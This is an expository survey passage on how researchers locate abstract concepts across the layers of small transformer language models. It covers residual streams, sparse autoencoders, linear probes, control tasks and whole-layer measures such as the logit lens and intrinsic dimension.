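# Where abstract concepts are located across the layers of small transformer models

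## Layers, features and what it means to locate a concept

Most language models in use today are transformers, neural networks that process text through a stack of layers. In a common account, early layers handle words, middle layers handle abstract concepts, and late layers prepare the output. This matters in practice because anyone who wants to detect or alter a concept inside a model has to pick a layer to work on. Much of the detailed evidence comes from small models, with between about 70 million and 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Whether that evidence supports the account depends a good deal on what "layer", "abstract" and "located" mean, and two studies can seem to contradict each other only because they use one of these words differently.

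### Blocks and the running sum

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes the next steps in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. GPT-2 turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers, adds information about the token's position, and passes the result through 12 blocks of identical design. Each block, also called a layer, consists of an attention step and a feed-forward step. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at "it" can take in information from an earlier noun. The feed-forward step then processes each position separately. After the last block, the model uses the final vector to give each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

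Neither step replaces the vector. Each one computes an update and adds it to what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. If $h^{(0)}$ is the starting vector at some position and $\Delta^{(k)}$ is everything that block $k$ adds there, the state after block $\ell$ is

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + \Delta^{(1)} + \Delta^{(2)} + \dots + \Delta^{(\ell)}$$

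*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives the same formula with a separate term for each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention step.

Much of the difficulty in locating a concept comes from this sum. What a block adds stays in the stream unless a later block cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads cancel earlier material by writing the negative of what they read. Later blocks receive only the total. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that layer 30 cannot read the output of layer 3 on its own. The vector after block 8 therefore mixes the original token with eight rounds of updates, and finding a concept in it does not reveal which block put it there.

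### Where the recording happens

A hook point is the exact place where a researcher records activations. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) used three per layer in Google's Gemma 2 models: the output of the attention heads, the output of the feed-forward step, and the residual stream after both. The residual stream holds everything accumulated so far, while the other two hold only that layer's contribution. "Layer 12" can therefore mean quite different vectors, and the choice can change a study's result. The same vector can also have two names, since the stream after block 3 is the stream before block 4. Some architectures lack a hook point that others have. The Pythia research models (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), for example, run attention and feed-forward in parallel from the same input, so there is no intermediate state between the two steps to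 record.

Papers also number layers differently, which is a smaller source of confusion. Lieberum and colleagues count from 0, so their layer 12 is the thirteenth of Gemma-2-2B's 26 blocks. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists the same model with 27 layers, probably because it counts the starting embedding as a layer.

Comparing models of different depth requires a common scale. Relative depth is a layer's position as a percentage of the model's total number of layers, so block 3 of 12 and block 4 of 16 are both at 25%. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) reports that layers at similar relative depths produce similar activations in models with 16 to 80 layers, which is one reason to think the scale is meaningful.

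The table lists the main small models. Width is the length of the residual-stream vector. The figures for Pythia come from Biderman and colleagues, those for GPT-2 small and Gemma-3-1B from *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), and those for Gemma-2-2B from Google's report *Gemma 2* (2024). For Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) gives the number of layers and the width, and *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) gives the parameter count.

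| Model | Parameters | Layers | Width | One layer as a share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 6 | 512 | 17% |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 12 | 768 | 8% |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 12 | 768 | 8% |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 24 | 1,024 | 4% |
| Pythia-1B | 1.0 billion | 16 | 2,048 | 6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1 billion | 26 | 1,152 | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 16 | 2,048 | 6% |
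| Gemma-2-2B | 2.6 billion | 26 | 2,304 | 4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 32 | 2,560 | 3% |

Larger models do not always have more layers. Pythia-410M has 24, while Pythia-1B has only 16. Pythia-70M has six, so "early", "middle" and "late" cover two layers each, and a shift of one layer moves a finding by a sixth of the network. Researchers also train small transformers from scratch on board-game moves or simple stories, which lets them control what there is to learn.

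### Features, and why there may be more of them than dimensions

Here, a concept is a property of text that people can name, such as negation, sentiment or credibility. A feature is a direction in the model's activation space (or, later, an entry in a learned dictionary) that responds to some property of the input. The linear representation hypothesis holds that the model represents a concept as a direction, and that the activation vector extends further along that direction the more strongly the concept is present. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in their review of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider the hypothesis well supported for some concepts, but think that in some models it does not hold for every concept.

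GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so it can hold at most 768 directions at right angles to each other. Text surely has more nameable properties than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that models represent more features than they have dimensions by letting feature directions overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the geometry of such a case.

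Three arrows of length 1 can represent red, green and blue on a sheet of paper if they start from one point and are 120 degrees apart. Each pair has an inner product of −1/2. If only red is present, with strength $t$, the reading along the red arrow is $t$ and the readings along the other two are $-t/2$. Setting negative readings to zero then recovers the colour exactly. If red and green are both present at strength $t$, the readings are $t/2$, $t/2$ and $-t$, so each colour present registers at half its strength. If all three are equally present, the arrows cancel and the result is the same as if no colour were present. Overlapping features therefore cause little error as long as few are active at once.

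*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small trained networks do arrive at arrangements like this one, but cautioned that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Under superposition, a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so neurons don't necessarily correspond one-to-one with concepts. A linear classifier can also miss a concept that is present. Shi and colleagues pack two features into one dimension and show that no linear readout can explain more than half of either feature's variance, while a nonlinear readout can explain nearly all of it when the features are rare.

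### What a sparse autoencoder computes

If features overlap and nobody knows them in advance, researchers have to estimate them. The most popular tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues define it with two equations. For an activation vector $x$ with $n$ numbers,

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

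$$\hat{x}(f) = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation produces $M$ activation strengths, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. The function $\sigma$ never outputs negative values and, together with the training, leaves most strengths at zero. The second equation rebuilds the vector from the dictionary directions, which are the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$. It multiplies each active direction by its strength, sums the results, and adds a constant offset to get $\hat{x}$.

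The researcher chooses the dictionary size $M$, so it doesn't measure how many features a layer has. Cho and colleagues analysed dictionaries with 24,576 entries per layer for GPT-2 small and 16,384 for Gemma-2-2B, while Lieberum and colleagues went up to about a million on three of Gemma-2-2B's layers. Dictionaries are also incomplete. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing GPT-2 small's activations with SAE reconstructions cut its performance by 10% when the dictionaries were trained on task-specific data and by 40% when they were trained on the full distribution. They also note that the field has no satisfactory formal definition of a feature. Lieberum and colleagues call dictionary entries "latents" for that reason, to distinguish them from whatever the model itself represents.

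Each SAE is trained on activations from one hook point. If a concept enters the residual stream early and stays there, the SAE for each later layer may contain a feature for it. Counting these features shows where a concept is present, but not where the model computes it.

### Three senses of "located"

Suppose block 3 of a 12-layer model detects that a sentence contains a negation and adds a direction for negation to the stream. No later block cancels the direction, so it is still there after block 12. Only block 8 uses it, to adjust the meaning of "good" in "not good", and the final conversion to probabilities does not use it.

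Suppose three teams now ask where negation is. The first trains a probe, a simple classifier, on the stream after each block. The probe succeeds from block 3 to block 12, and its best score could fall anywhere in that range. The second team inspects what each block adds to the stream and answers block 3. The third hides the negation direction from one block at a time and answers block 8, because the output changes only when the direction is hidden from that block. All three are right, because block 3 writes negation, block 8 uses it, and a probe can decode it after every block from 3 to 12.

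The method of intervention matters too. If the last team had instead deleted the direction from the stream itself, the output would have changed for a deletion after any of blocks 3 to 7, because block 8 reads the direction. A deletion after block 8 would have had no effect. A careless reader of that curve would conclude that the concept is "in layers 3 to 7", but blocks 4 to 7 neither compute nor use it.

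Trained networks show the same separation. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small models trained on nested brackets. At a closing bracket, probes could recover the nesting depth, the distance to the matching opener and the identity of the bracket currently open. Deleting the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, while masking the attention link to the matching opener made performance collapse. The two interventions are not strictly comparable, but the null result for depth and distance does not depend on the comparison. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in vision transformers that count objects. At the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the image patches showing the objects, yet replacing those patches' activations no longer affected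 the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them flipped the answer, although probes could recover little of the count there.

Shi and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their six-level scale for grading claims about features, which places decodability on the two lowest levels and causal use only on the fifth. Sharkey and colleagues cite work suggesting that representations can spread over several layers, so some concepts may have no single location in any of these senses.

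### Four meanings of "abstract"

"Abstract" is no more settled. Studies of layers use at least four working meanings:

- The label. A person or a language model looks at the texts that activate a feature and describes what they share, and the description sounds abstract.
- Invariance to wording or language. The feature responds to "it is not raining", "no rain fell" and "il ne pleut pas" alike.
- Dependence on wide context. The activation depends on much of the preceding text and not just on the current word, which is what *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) quantifies as feature nonlocality.
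- Distance from token identity. At the near end are the single-token features that Cho and colleagues study, which fire on one vocabulary item and its variants; abstract features are those far from this end.

These measures can disagree. A feature that fires only on the word "justice" gets an abstract-sounding label but is as close to a token as a feature can be. One that fires on "dog", "chien" and "perro" is invariant to language but needs no context beyond the word. A feature for "this text is in French" fires on thousands of different tokens, so it is far from any one of them, but it stops firing when the text is translated into another language. A feature that tracks whether a bracket opened 200 tokens ago is still open depends on very wide context, but few people would call it a meaningful concept. If such features peak at different depths, the layer with the most "abstract" features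 will depend on the measure used.

### The claim to be tested

The early part of the common picture is based on detokenisation, the merging of word pieces into words. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to a study of neurons that responded to "Libertarian", which the model received as "Libert" and "arian". In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) examined twelve models and found that the merging takes 1 to 5 layers with rotary position encoding, which most recent models use, and 5 to 10 with learned absolute positions, which GPT-2 uses. Ten layers would be most of GPT-2 small, so the merging may not be confined to early layers in the smallest models.

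*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reports that across 11 models, neurons that promote particular next tokens appear around the midpoint and become less common at about 90% depth, as neurons that suppress tokens replace them. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) also proposes three phases across depth.

The middle part concerns abstract concepts, and researchers sometimes assume it when they design a study. *Breaking the Block* (2025) examined features from a single layer of each model, layer 9 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on the grounds that semantic representations are most prominent in middle-to-late layers. That may well be true, but a study that looks only there cannot provide evidence for it. A testable version of the claim would be that, in a given small model and at a given hook point, concepts that count as abstract on a stated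 measure are more often decodable (or written, or used) in the middle third of the layers than before or after it.

Small models suit this test because public tools cover every layer. Lieberum and colleagues released SAEs for all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, but for only three of the 46 layers of the 27-billion-parameter version. Biderman and colleagues published 154 training checkpoints for each Pythia model. Small models also need less compute. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) made Llama-3.2-1B its default because it was the lightest of ten models. The paper used TransformerLens, a public library for recording and changing activations.

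The results may not carry over to frontier models, the largest and most capable systems. GPT-3 had 96 layers, eight times as many as GPT-2 small. Behaviour can also change with size within a model family. Biderman and colleagues found that in Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, task accuracy came to correlate with how often the relevant terms appeared in the training data. This pattern was largely absent in the smaller models, although all the models saw the same data in the same order.

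## What can be read from each layer: probes and whole-layer measures

The most common way to look for a concept in a model's layers is to train a probe on each layer, which tests only whether the concept can be decoded there. Other measures need no labels and describe all of a layer's activations together. Both probe accuracy and these whole-layer measures often peak somewhere in the middle of the network, but a peak alone does not show that abstract concepts are located there.

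### From activations to a score for each layer

Suppose the concept is toxicity. A researcher collects texts labelled toxic or harmless, runs each one through the model, and records the activation vector $h^{(\ell)}$ after layer $\ell$, often at the last token, because that position can draw on the whole text. A linear probe turns the vector into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h^{(\ell)} + b)}}$$

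Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for toxic texts and close to 0 for harmless ones. The language model does not change. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new texts and repeats this at every layer, which gives a curve of accuracy over depth.

A difference-of-means direction is simpler still, because it requires no iterative training. The researcher averages the activations of the positive texts, subtracts the average of the negative ones, and scores any new activation by how far it extends along the resulting direction:

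$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}, \qquad s(h) = \frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|} \cdot h$$

In a simplified example where each activation has only two numbers, the toxic texts give (4, 1) and (3, 3), and the harmless ones give (1, 1) and (2, 3). The class averages are (3.5, 2) and (1.5, 2), and their difference is (2, 0), so the score depends only on the first number. The toxic texts score 4 and 3, the harmless ones score 1 and 2, and a threshold of 2.5, halfway between the class averages, separates the two classes.

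Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, used this recipe for four concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, with 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative texts per concept, a fifth of them held out for testing. They preferred it to a trained classifier because of earlier evidence that difference-of-means directions have more influence on the model's output. They used the difference-of-means direction for their score curves but measured accuracy with a corrected direction, $\Sigma_w^{-1}\theta$, which gives less weight to directions along which texts of the same class differ widely.

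### One curve, three answers

A curve over layers still has to become a statement such as "toxicity is at layer 3", and there are several rules for doing that. Suppose a probe scores as follows, with layer 0 as the starting embedding:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 70 | 80 | 85 | 86 | 86 |
| Gain over the layer before | – | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The best layer is 3, the first to reach 86. The steepest rise is at layer 1, which brings 10 points. The centre-of-gravity rule averages the layer numbers, weighting each one by the gain it brings:

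$$\frac{1 \cdot 10 + 2 \cdot 5 + 3 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot 0}{10 + 5 + 1 + 0} = \frac{23}{16} \approx 1.4$$

The best layer suits someone building a detector, but it often depends on tiny differences in score. With 2,000 test texts, a score of 86 has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so layers 2 to 4 are hard to tell apart. The steepest rise is more relevant to where the concept is written. The centre of gravity uses the whole curve, but it can fall on a layer where the score doesn't rise. If a 12-layer model gains 10 points at layer 1 and another 10 at layer 11, the centre of gravity is layer 6. If every layer adds the same gain, it is 6.5, so a concept that builds up evenly across the network appears to sit in the middle.

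### BERT and the classical pipeline

The gain-weighted formula comes from Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. BERT is a Google model that learned by filling in masked words and, unlike GPT-2, can use the text on both sides of a word. The question was whether its layers follow the order of older language software, which labelled parts of speech first, then worked out the grammar, then the meaning. Tenney and colleagues trained probes on eight labelling tasks, from parts of speech to coreference (deciding which phrases refer to the same thing). Each probe received a learned mix of layer $\ell$ and all layers before it, so the difference between neighbouring probes, $\Delta^{(\ell)}$, measures what layer $\ell$ adds to everything already available:

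$$\bar{E}_{\Delta}[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \cdot \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" defines two weighted averages of layer number. The "expected layer" weights each layer by how much a probe's score improves when that layer is added to the ones below it. The "center of gravity" weights each layer by its mixing weight in a probe that has access to every layer.

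In BERT-large, which has 24 layers, parts of speech came earliest, followed by constituents, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The order was much the same in BERT-base, which has 12. In BERT-large the gains were highest in layers 1 to 7 for many tasks, but the mixing weights concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy examples that a probe can guess from shallow statistics; 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0. The tasks closest to meaning were the hardest to place, because the mixing weights were close to uniform for relations between entities and for properties of the participants in an event. Uniform weights over layers 0 to 24 give an average layer of 12, which is the artefact described above.

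Individual sentences did not always follow the average order either. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes had labelled Toronto as the thing being smoked by layer 2 or 3. The entity label changed from a place to an organisation, the sports team, only in layers 3 to 7, as Tenney and colleagues showed on their conference poster.

*Model Internal Sleuthing*, a 2025 paper on word identity and inflection in newer models, summarizes the early research on BERT and GPT-2 as finding surface features in the lower layers, syntax in the middle and semantics in the upper layers. People sometimes cite this early research for the claim that abstract concepts are in the middle layers, but if "abstract" means semantic, the BERT literature put them near the top.

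Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, suspected that the ordering partly reflected how much text each task requires. They defined context length as the distance between the earliest and latest token that a prediction involves, and recomputed the expected layer in BERT-base separately for short and long cases. Grammatical dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities in every range of lengths. But if the test set contains only long dependencies (9 tokens or more) and only short entities (3 to 5), the dependencies have the higher expected layer. By varying the mix of lengths, they obtained 196 different rankings of seven tasks, out of 5,040 possible, so the data constrain the order but are far from determining it.

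In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-tested the pipeline claim with rank statistics. They began with results from Jawahar and colleagues (2019), who trained separate probes on each layer of BERT-base for ten tasks. Performance peaked at layers 3 and 4 for the two surface tasks, such as recognising sentence length; at 6, 7 and 9 for the three syntactic tasks; and at 6, 7, 9, 9 and 12 for the five semantic tasks. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and around 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.596 between these layers and the supposed pipeline, but only 0.269 without the surface tasks. Niu and colleagues then built a probe that learns weights over token positions as well as layers, and ran it with 20 random seeds. Its τ was 0.503 with the surface tasks and 0.134 without them.

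Niu and colleagues also argue that the expected layer is fallacious in principle, because it weights a score by layer numbers, which are ordinal. This seems a little strict, since layer numbers count processing steps, and an average misleads only to the extent that the steps are unequal. Their other points are harder to answer. The gains peaked within the first four layers for all eight of Tenney's tasks, and at the very first layer for six of them. On one task, the layer with the most weight varied across sentences with a standard deviation of 2.16 layers under one random seed and 0.78 under another. They grant that the expected layers correlate strongly with the pipeline order ($r = 0.933$ over eight tasks), although the mixing-weight averages do not ($r = 0.319$). They conclude that the data fit equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all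 the layers, with semantic information spread most evenly.

According to *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026), assigning linguistic functions to layers has since largely fallen out of use, because the methods could not disentangle their results. But *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction* (Aoyama and Schneider, 2022) replicated the layer-wise localisation from BERT's own word predictions, so trained classifiers alone did not produce it. *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT* (2025) found that layer 9 was best at telling "noun to noun" phrases from versions in scrambled word order, in line with earlier results that favoured middle and late-middle layers. The
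 evidence still supports a contrast between surface properties, which are easiest to read from early layers, and nearly everything else, which is easier to read from the middle onwards. Finer distinctions, such as syntax before semantics, have much weaker support.

### When the probe learns the task itself

A more basic problem with probes is that a high score may reflect what the probe learned in training rather than anything the model computed. The input text already determines whether it is toxic, so no layer can add information about toxicity. A powerful enough probe, given enough examples, could learn to detect toxicity from the raw tokens.

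Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking probes against a control task. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be a verb and "ran" always a preposition. A probe can only solve this task by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The figures below are for ELMo, a language model that predates BERT and uses recurrent networks rather than a transformer.

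| Probe and layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units, layer 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

On the real task, the linear probe and the larger network score almost the same. The control task shows that the network could have reached its score largely by memorising words. Shrinking the network's hidden layer reliably helped, but dropout, then the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not.

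The comparison between the two linear probes matters more for questions about depth. Accuracy is slightly higher at layer 1, but selectivity is clearly higher at layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read at layer 1, which helps any probe there on tasks where the word alone often determines the answer. The same could happen with toxicity or sentiment, because a probe on an early layer can do well by memorising a list of offensive or enthusiastic words. Correcting for this would tend to make the concept appear deeper in the network.

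*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are poor stand-ins for linguistic tasks because the ideal solution to one is pure memorisation. A word like "love" would always be labelled a noun or always a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where a control task gave a misleading result. Its method prompts the language model for the label instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task, which would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison. Other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. The likely explanation is that the random labels can be recovered from the activations, because the activations identify the word and the word determines the label.

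Random-label controls also don't detect confounds. If all the toxic examples come from one website and all the harmless ones from another, the probe may learn the websites' styles and still have high selectivity. A control has to address the particular shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives an example from models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Its probes predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning lead to success when inserted into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. To rule this out, the paper trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and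 1 is perfect.

The other remedy is to measure how hard it is to predict the labels from the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. One way to compute this is to send the labels in batches and train the probe on each batch before it predicts the next. A label to which the probe gave probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to send, so the total is smaller when the probe learns regularities quickly.

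Suppose there are 2,000 yes-or-no labels, and the probes on two layers both end up 90% accurate. On layer A the probe guesses at random for the first 100 examples and then jumps to 90%. On layer B it needs 1,000 examples to get there. A random guess costs 1 bit per label, and a well-calibrated probe that is right 90% of the time costs 0.469 bits on average. The totals are

$$A: \; 100 + 1{,}900 \times 0.469 \approx 991 \text{ bits}, \qquad B: \; 1{,}000 + 1{,}000 \times 0.469 = 1{,}469 \text{ bits}$$

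Final accuracy does not distinguish the two layers, but layer B needs almost 50% more bits. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* also reports that description length gives more stable results than standard probes. Like selectivity, description length measures how accessible a concept is at a layer, but it does not show which layer produced the concept.

### The layer where the score rises fastest

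Palit and colleagues rejected the most accurate layer because of that last problem. They wanted to trace which earlier features of the model cause a probe to fire, so they needed the layer where the model builds the concept. They argue that high accuracy may only mean that the residual stream still carries something encoded many layers earlier. They chose the layer at which the average probe score of the positive texts rises most in a single step, provided that its accuracy was within 2 to 8% of the best. They call it the belief layer. Depth in the table is the layer number divided by the number of layers.

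| Concept | Texts compared | Gemma-2-2B: layer (depth), accuracy | Llama-3.2-1B: layer (depth), accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Toxic sentences and polite rewrites | 22 (85%), 90.0% | 14 (88%), 90.9% |
| Sentiment | Positive and negative film reviews | 21 (81%), 80.1% | 15 (94%), 63.0% |
| Reasoning | Multi-step and single-step questions | 15 (58%), 87.6% | 9 (56%), 76.5% |
| Truthfulness | True and false statements | 14 (54%), 88.2% | 1 (6%), 55.2% |

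Only three of the eight locations are in the middle third of the network. Four are in the last third, including all those for toxicity and sentiment. Taken at face value, this is evidence against a single zone for abstract concepts, at least if a concept is "located" where it is written.

The table probably should not be taken at face value, though. The clearest problem is truthfulness in Llama-3.2-1B, where the probe was right 55.2% of the time (guessing gives 50%) and accuracy hardly changed from layer to layer. The largest step in a nearly flat curve is often noise, so finding it at layer 1 is not evidence that the model evaluates truth at 6% of its depth. The paper itself describes the encoding of truthfulness at this scale as weak.

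In both models, a probe could decode toxicity from early layers onwards. In Gemma-2-2B, two features in the very first layer carried most of the signal, one for derogatory words about a person's intelligence and the other for expletives and slurs. The dataset pairs each toxic sentence with a polite version on the same topic, but making a sentence polite usually means removing the offensive words, so detecting those words may be enough to tell the two versions apart. That would not explain why the score rises fastest at layer 22.

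The model may form a fuller representation of toxicity there, or the rule itself may be responsible. The score is an inner product, so it grows when the activation vectors get longer, even if the classes are no better separated. The rule also tracks only the positive texts, so the curve can rise even when the negative texts drift in the same direction and the classes are no easier to tell apart. A separation curve, which divides the distance between the classes by their spread, would avoid both problems, as does accuracy, which the worked example above used to find the steepest rise.

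The reasoning probe may succeed partly because its sources differ in style. Its two classes come from different question sets, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, and one of the features that best distinguished them fired on either-or phrases such as "formal or casual". Palit and colleagues warn that probes may pick up style instead of concepts when the two are correlated in the training data. The steepest-rise rule is an improvement on the best-layer rule, but it still has every weakness of the probe it relies on.

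### Measures that need no labels

With labels come the biases of whoever chose the examples, which is one reason to look at whole-layer measures. The logit lens is the simplest to run. It takes the model's own final conversion into next-token probabilities, a normalisation step followed by a matrix $W_U$, and applies it to the vector after an earlier layer:

$$p^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{norm}(h^{(\ell)})\big)$$

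The logit lens applies the model's unembedding matrix $W_U$ to a layer's hidden state to show what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. Early layers may encode useful information in a form that $W_U$ does not fit, in which case the lens returns nonsense. The tuned lens corrects for this by training a linear map $A_\ell h^{(\ell)} + b_\ell$ for each layer, so that the prediction from the converted vector matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. Neither lens needs labeled concepts. Aoyama and Schneider use a closely related method to read BERT's masked-word predictions layer by layer.

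Both lenses translate a layer's contents into vocabulary items, which limits what they can show about abstract concepts. If a middle layer encodes that a text is sarcastic, a lens will show this only to the extent that it changes the predicted next word. A model could therefore have represented many abstract concepts by layer 8 even if a lens shows no clear prediction before layer 15.

The intrinsic dimension of a layer's activations is the number of independent ways in which a point can move while staying within the cloud of observed activations. A sheet of paper crumpled into a ball takes up three dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is still two. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) reports that plotting intrinsic dimension by layer typically gives a bell-shaped curve for language models. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing*, 2025 research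 on Llama and OLMo models found a high-dimensional phase in the early-to-middle layers and interpreted it as the move from surface features to abstract ones. That would place the move earlier than the BERT results suggest.

The bell shape depends on how one counts dimensions. The participation ratio is an alternative based on the variances $\lambda_i$ of the activations along their principal axes:

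$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Three equal variances give a participation ratio of 3, while variances of 10, 1 and 1 give about 1.4, because one axis dominates. The participation ratio counts only straight axes, so the crumpled sheet counts as three-dimensional. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* found that the two measures correlate in OPT-1.3b, a small model from Meta. In the larger Pythia-6.9b, the participation ratio mostly rises with depth and does not follow a bell shape. Anyone using only the participation ratio on that model would conclude that the last layers are the richest.

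Researchers also compare layers by how useful their activations are for a range of practical tasks, using labels for those tasks rather than for one concept under study. *Model Internal Sleuthing* cites a 2025 finding that the intermediate layers of modern models often yield representations that transfer better to new tasks than the final layer does, and *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) notes that semantic signals are not always strongest at the end. It also cautions that studies across this literature measure different things, such as a probe's target, the similarity between layers or a geometric property, so those that agree about "the middle" may not be describing the same thing. The finding about transfer is useful for choosing a layer for a text classifier, but as evidence about concepts it mostly shows that the final layer is specialised for the model's training task.

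Measuring sparsity comes closer to counting features. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) decomposed activations into sums of a few learned directions, much as an SAE does, and estimated how many directions are active at once. Counting the non-zero coefficients gave too high a number, so they used measures that add up the coefficients and divide by the largest. Strengths of 1, 1 and 0.5 then count as 2.5 features. Their preferred measure, the normalised loss, adds a penalty for whatever the decomposition fails to reconstruct. On artificial data where the number of active directions was known, the estimates were close to the true number below about 20 and flattened out above that.

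Deng and colleagues applied the sparsity measure to every layer of four small BERT models (Tiny, Mini, Small and Medium). Activations were sparsest at the embedding layer, became less sparse with depth, and grew sparser again in the last layers. They consider this consistent with the intuition that deeper layers detect a larger number of higher-level features and that the final layers then keep only what is needed for the prediction.

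The curve is consistent with that explanation, but also with others. The measure estimates how many directions are active, not what they respond to, so a middle layer full of grammatical information would produce the same dip in sparsity as one full of abstract concepts. The normalised loss also rises when the decomposition fits badly, which could happen in middle layers for reasons unrelated to the number of features. The models also have few layers (two in BERT-Tiny and eight in BERT-Medium), so "the middle" may be a single layer. And BERT fills in masked words, whereas the explanation for the final layers refers to next-token prediction.

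### What a hump in the middle can mean

Any measure that grows with the amount of contextual information will tend to peak at mid-depth, whatever the model has learned. Information from the surrounding text can only enter after the starting embedding, and the model may discard what the prediction does not require before the final layer.

A peak of this kind indicates that activations in the middle layers have moved away from representing individual tokens but are not yet fully specialized for producing an output. The middle layers are therefore a sensible place to start looking for abstract concepts, and it would be surprising if none could be decoded there. But the peak does not show which concepts these layers hold, or whether the extra information consists of concepts at all, because partly merged word pieces, counts of open brackets and records of position would also raise it.

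A peak in a whole-layer measure also need not be a peak for each concept in that layer. In Gemma-2-2B, toxicity was decodable almost from the start, and its probe score rose fastest at 85% of the depth. No one could have predicted either observation from a bell-shaped curve of intrinsic dimension, though such a curve would be compatible with both.

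## Counts of what single neurons respond to

Counting neurons is a more direct way to find out which concepts a layer holds. A neuron here is one unit inside a block's feed-forward step. GPT-2 small has 3,072 of them per block, four times the width of its residual stream. If $x$ is the vector that enters the step, neuron $i$ compares it with its input weights $k_i$ and adds a multiple of its output weights $v_i$ to the stream. Apart from a constant, the whole step is

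$$a_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \Delta = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

where $a_i$ is the neuron's activation. Each neuron belongs to one layer, so its activity cannot be left over from an earlier one, as a probe's success can. It may still be reacting to a concept that an earlier layer computed. And someone has to decide what each neuron responds to, which turns out to be most of the difficulty.

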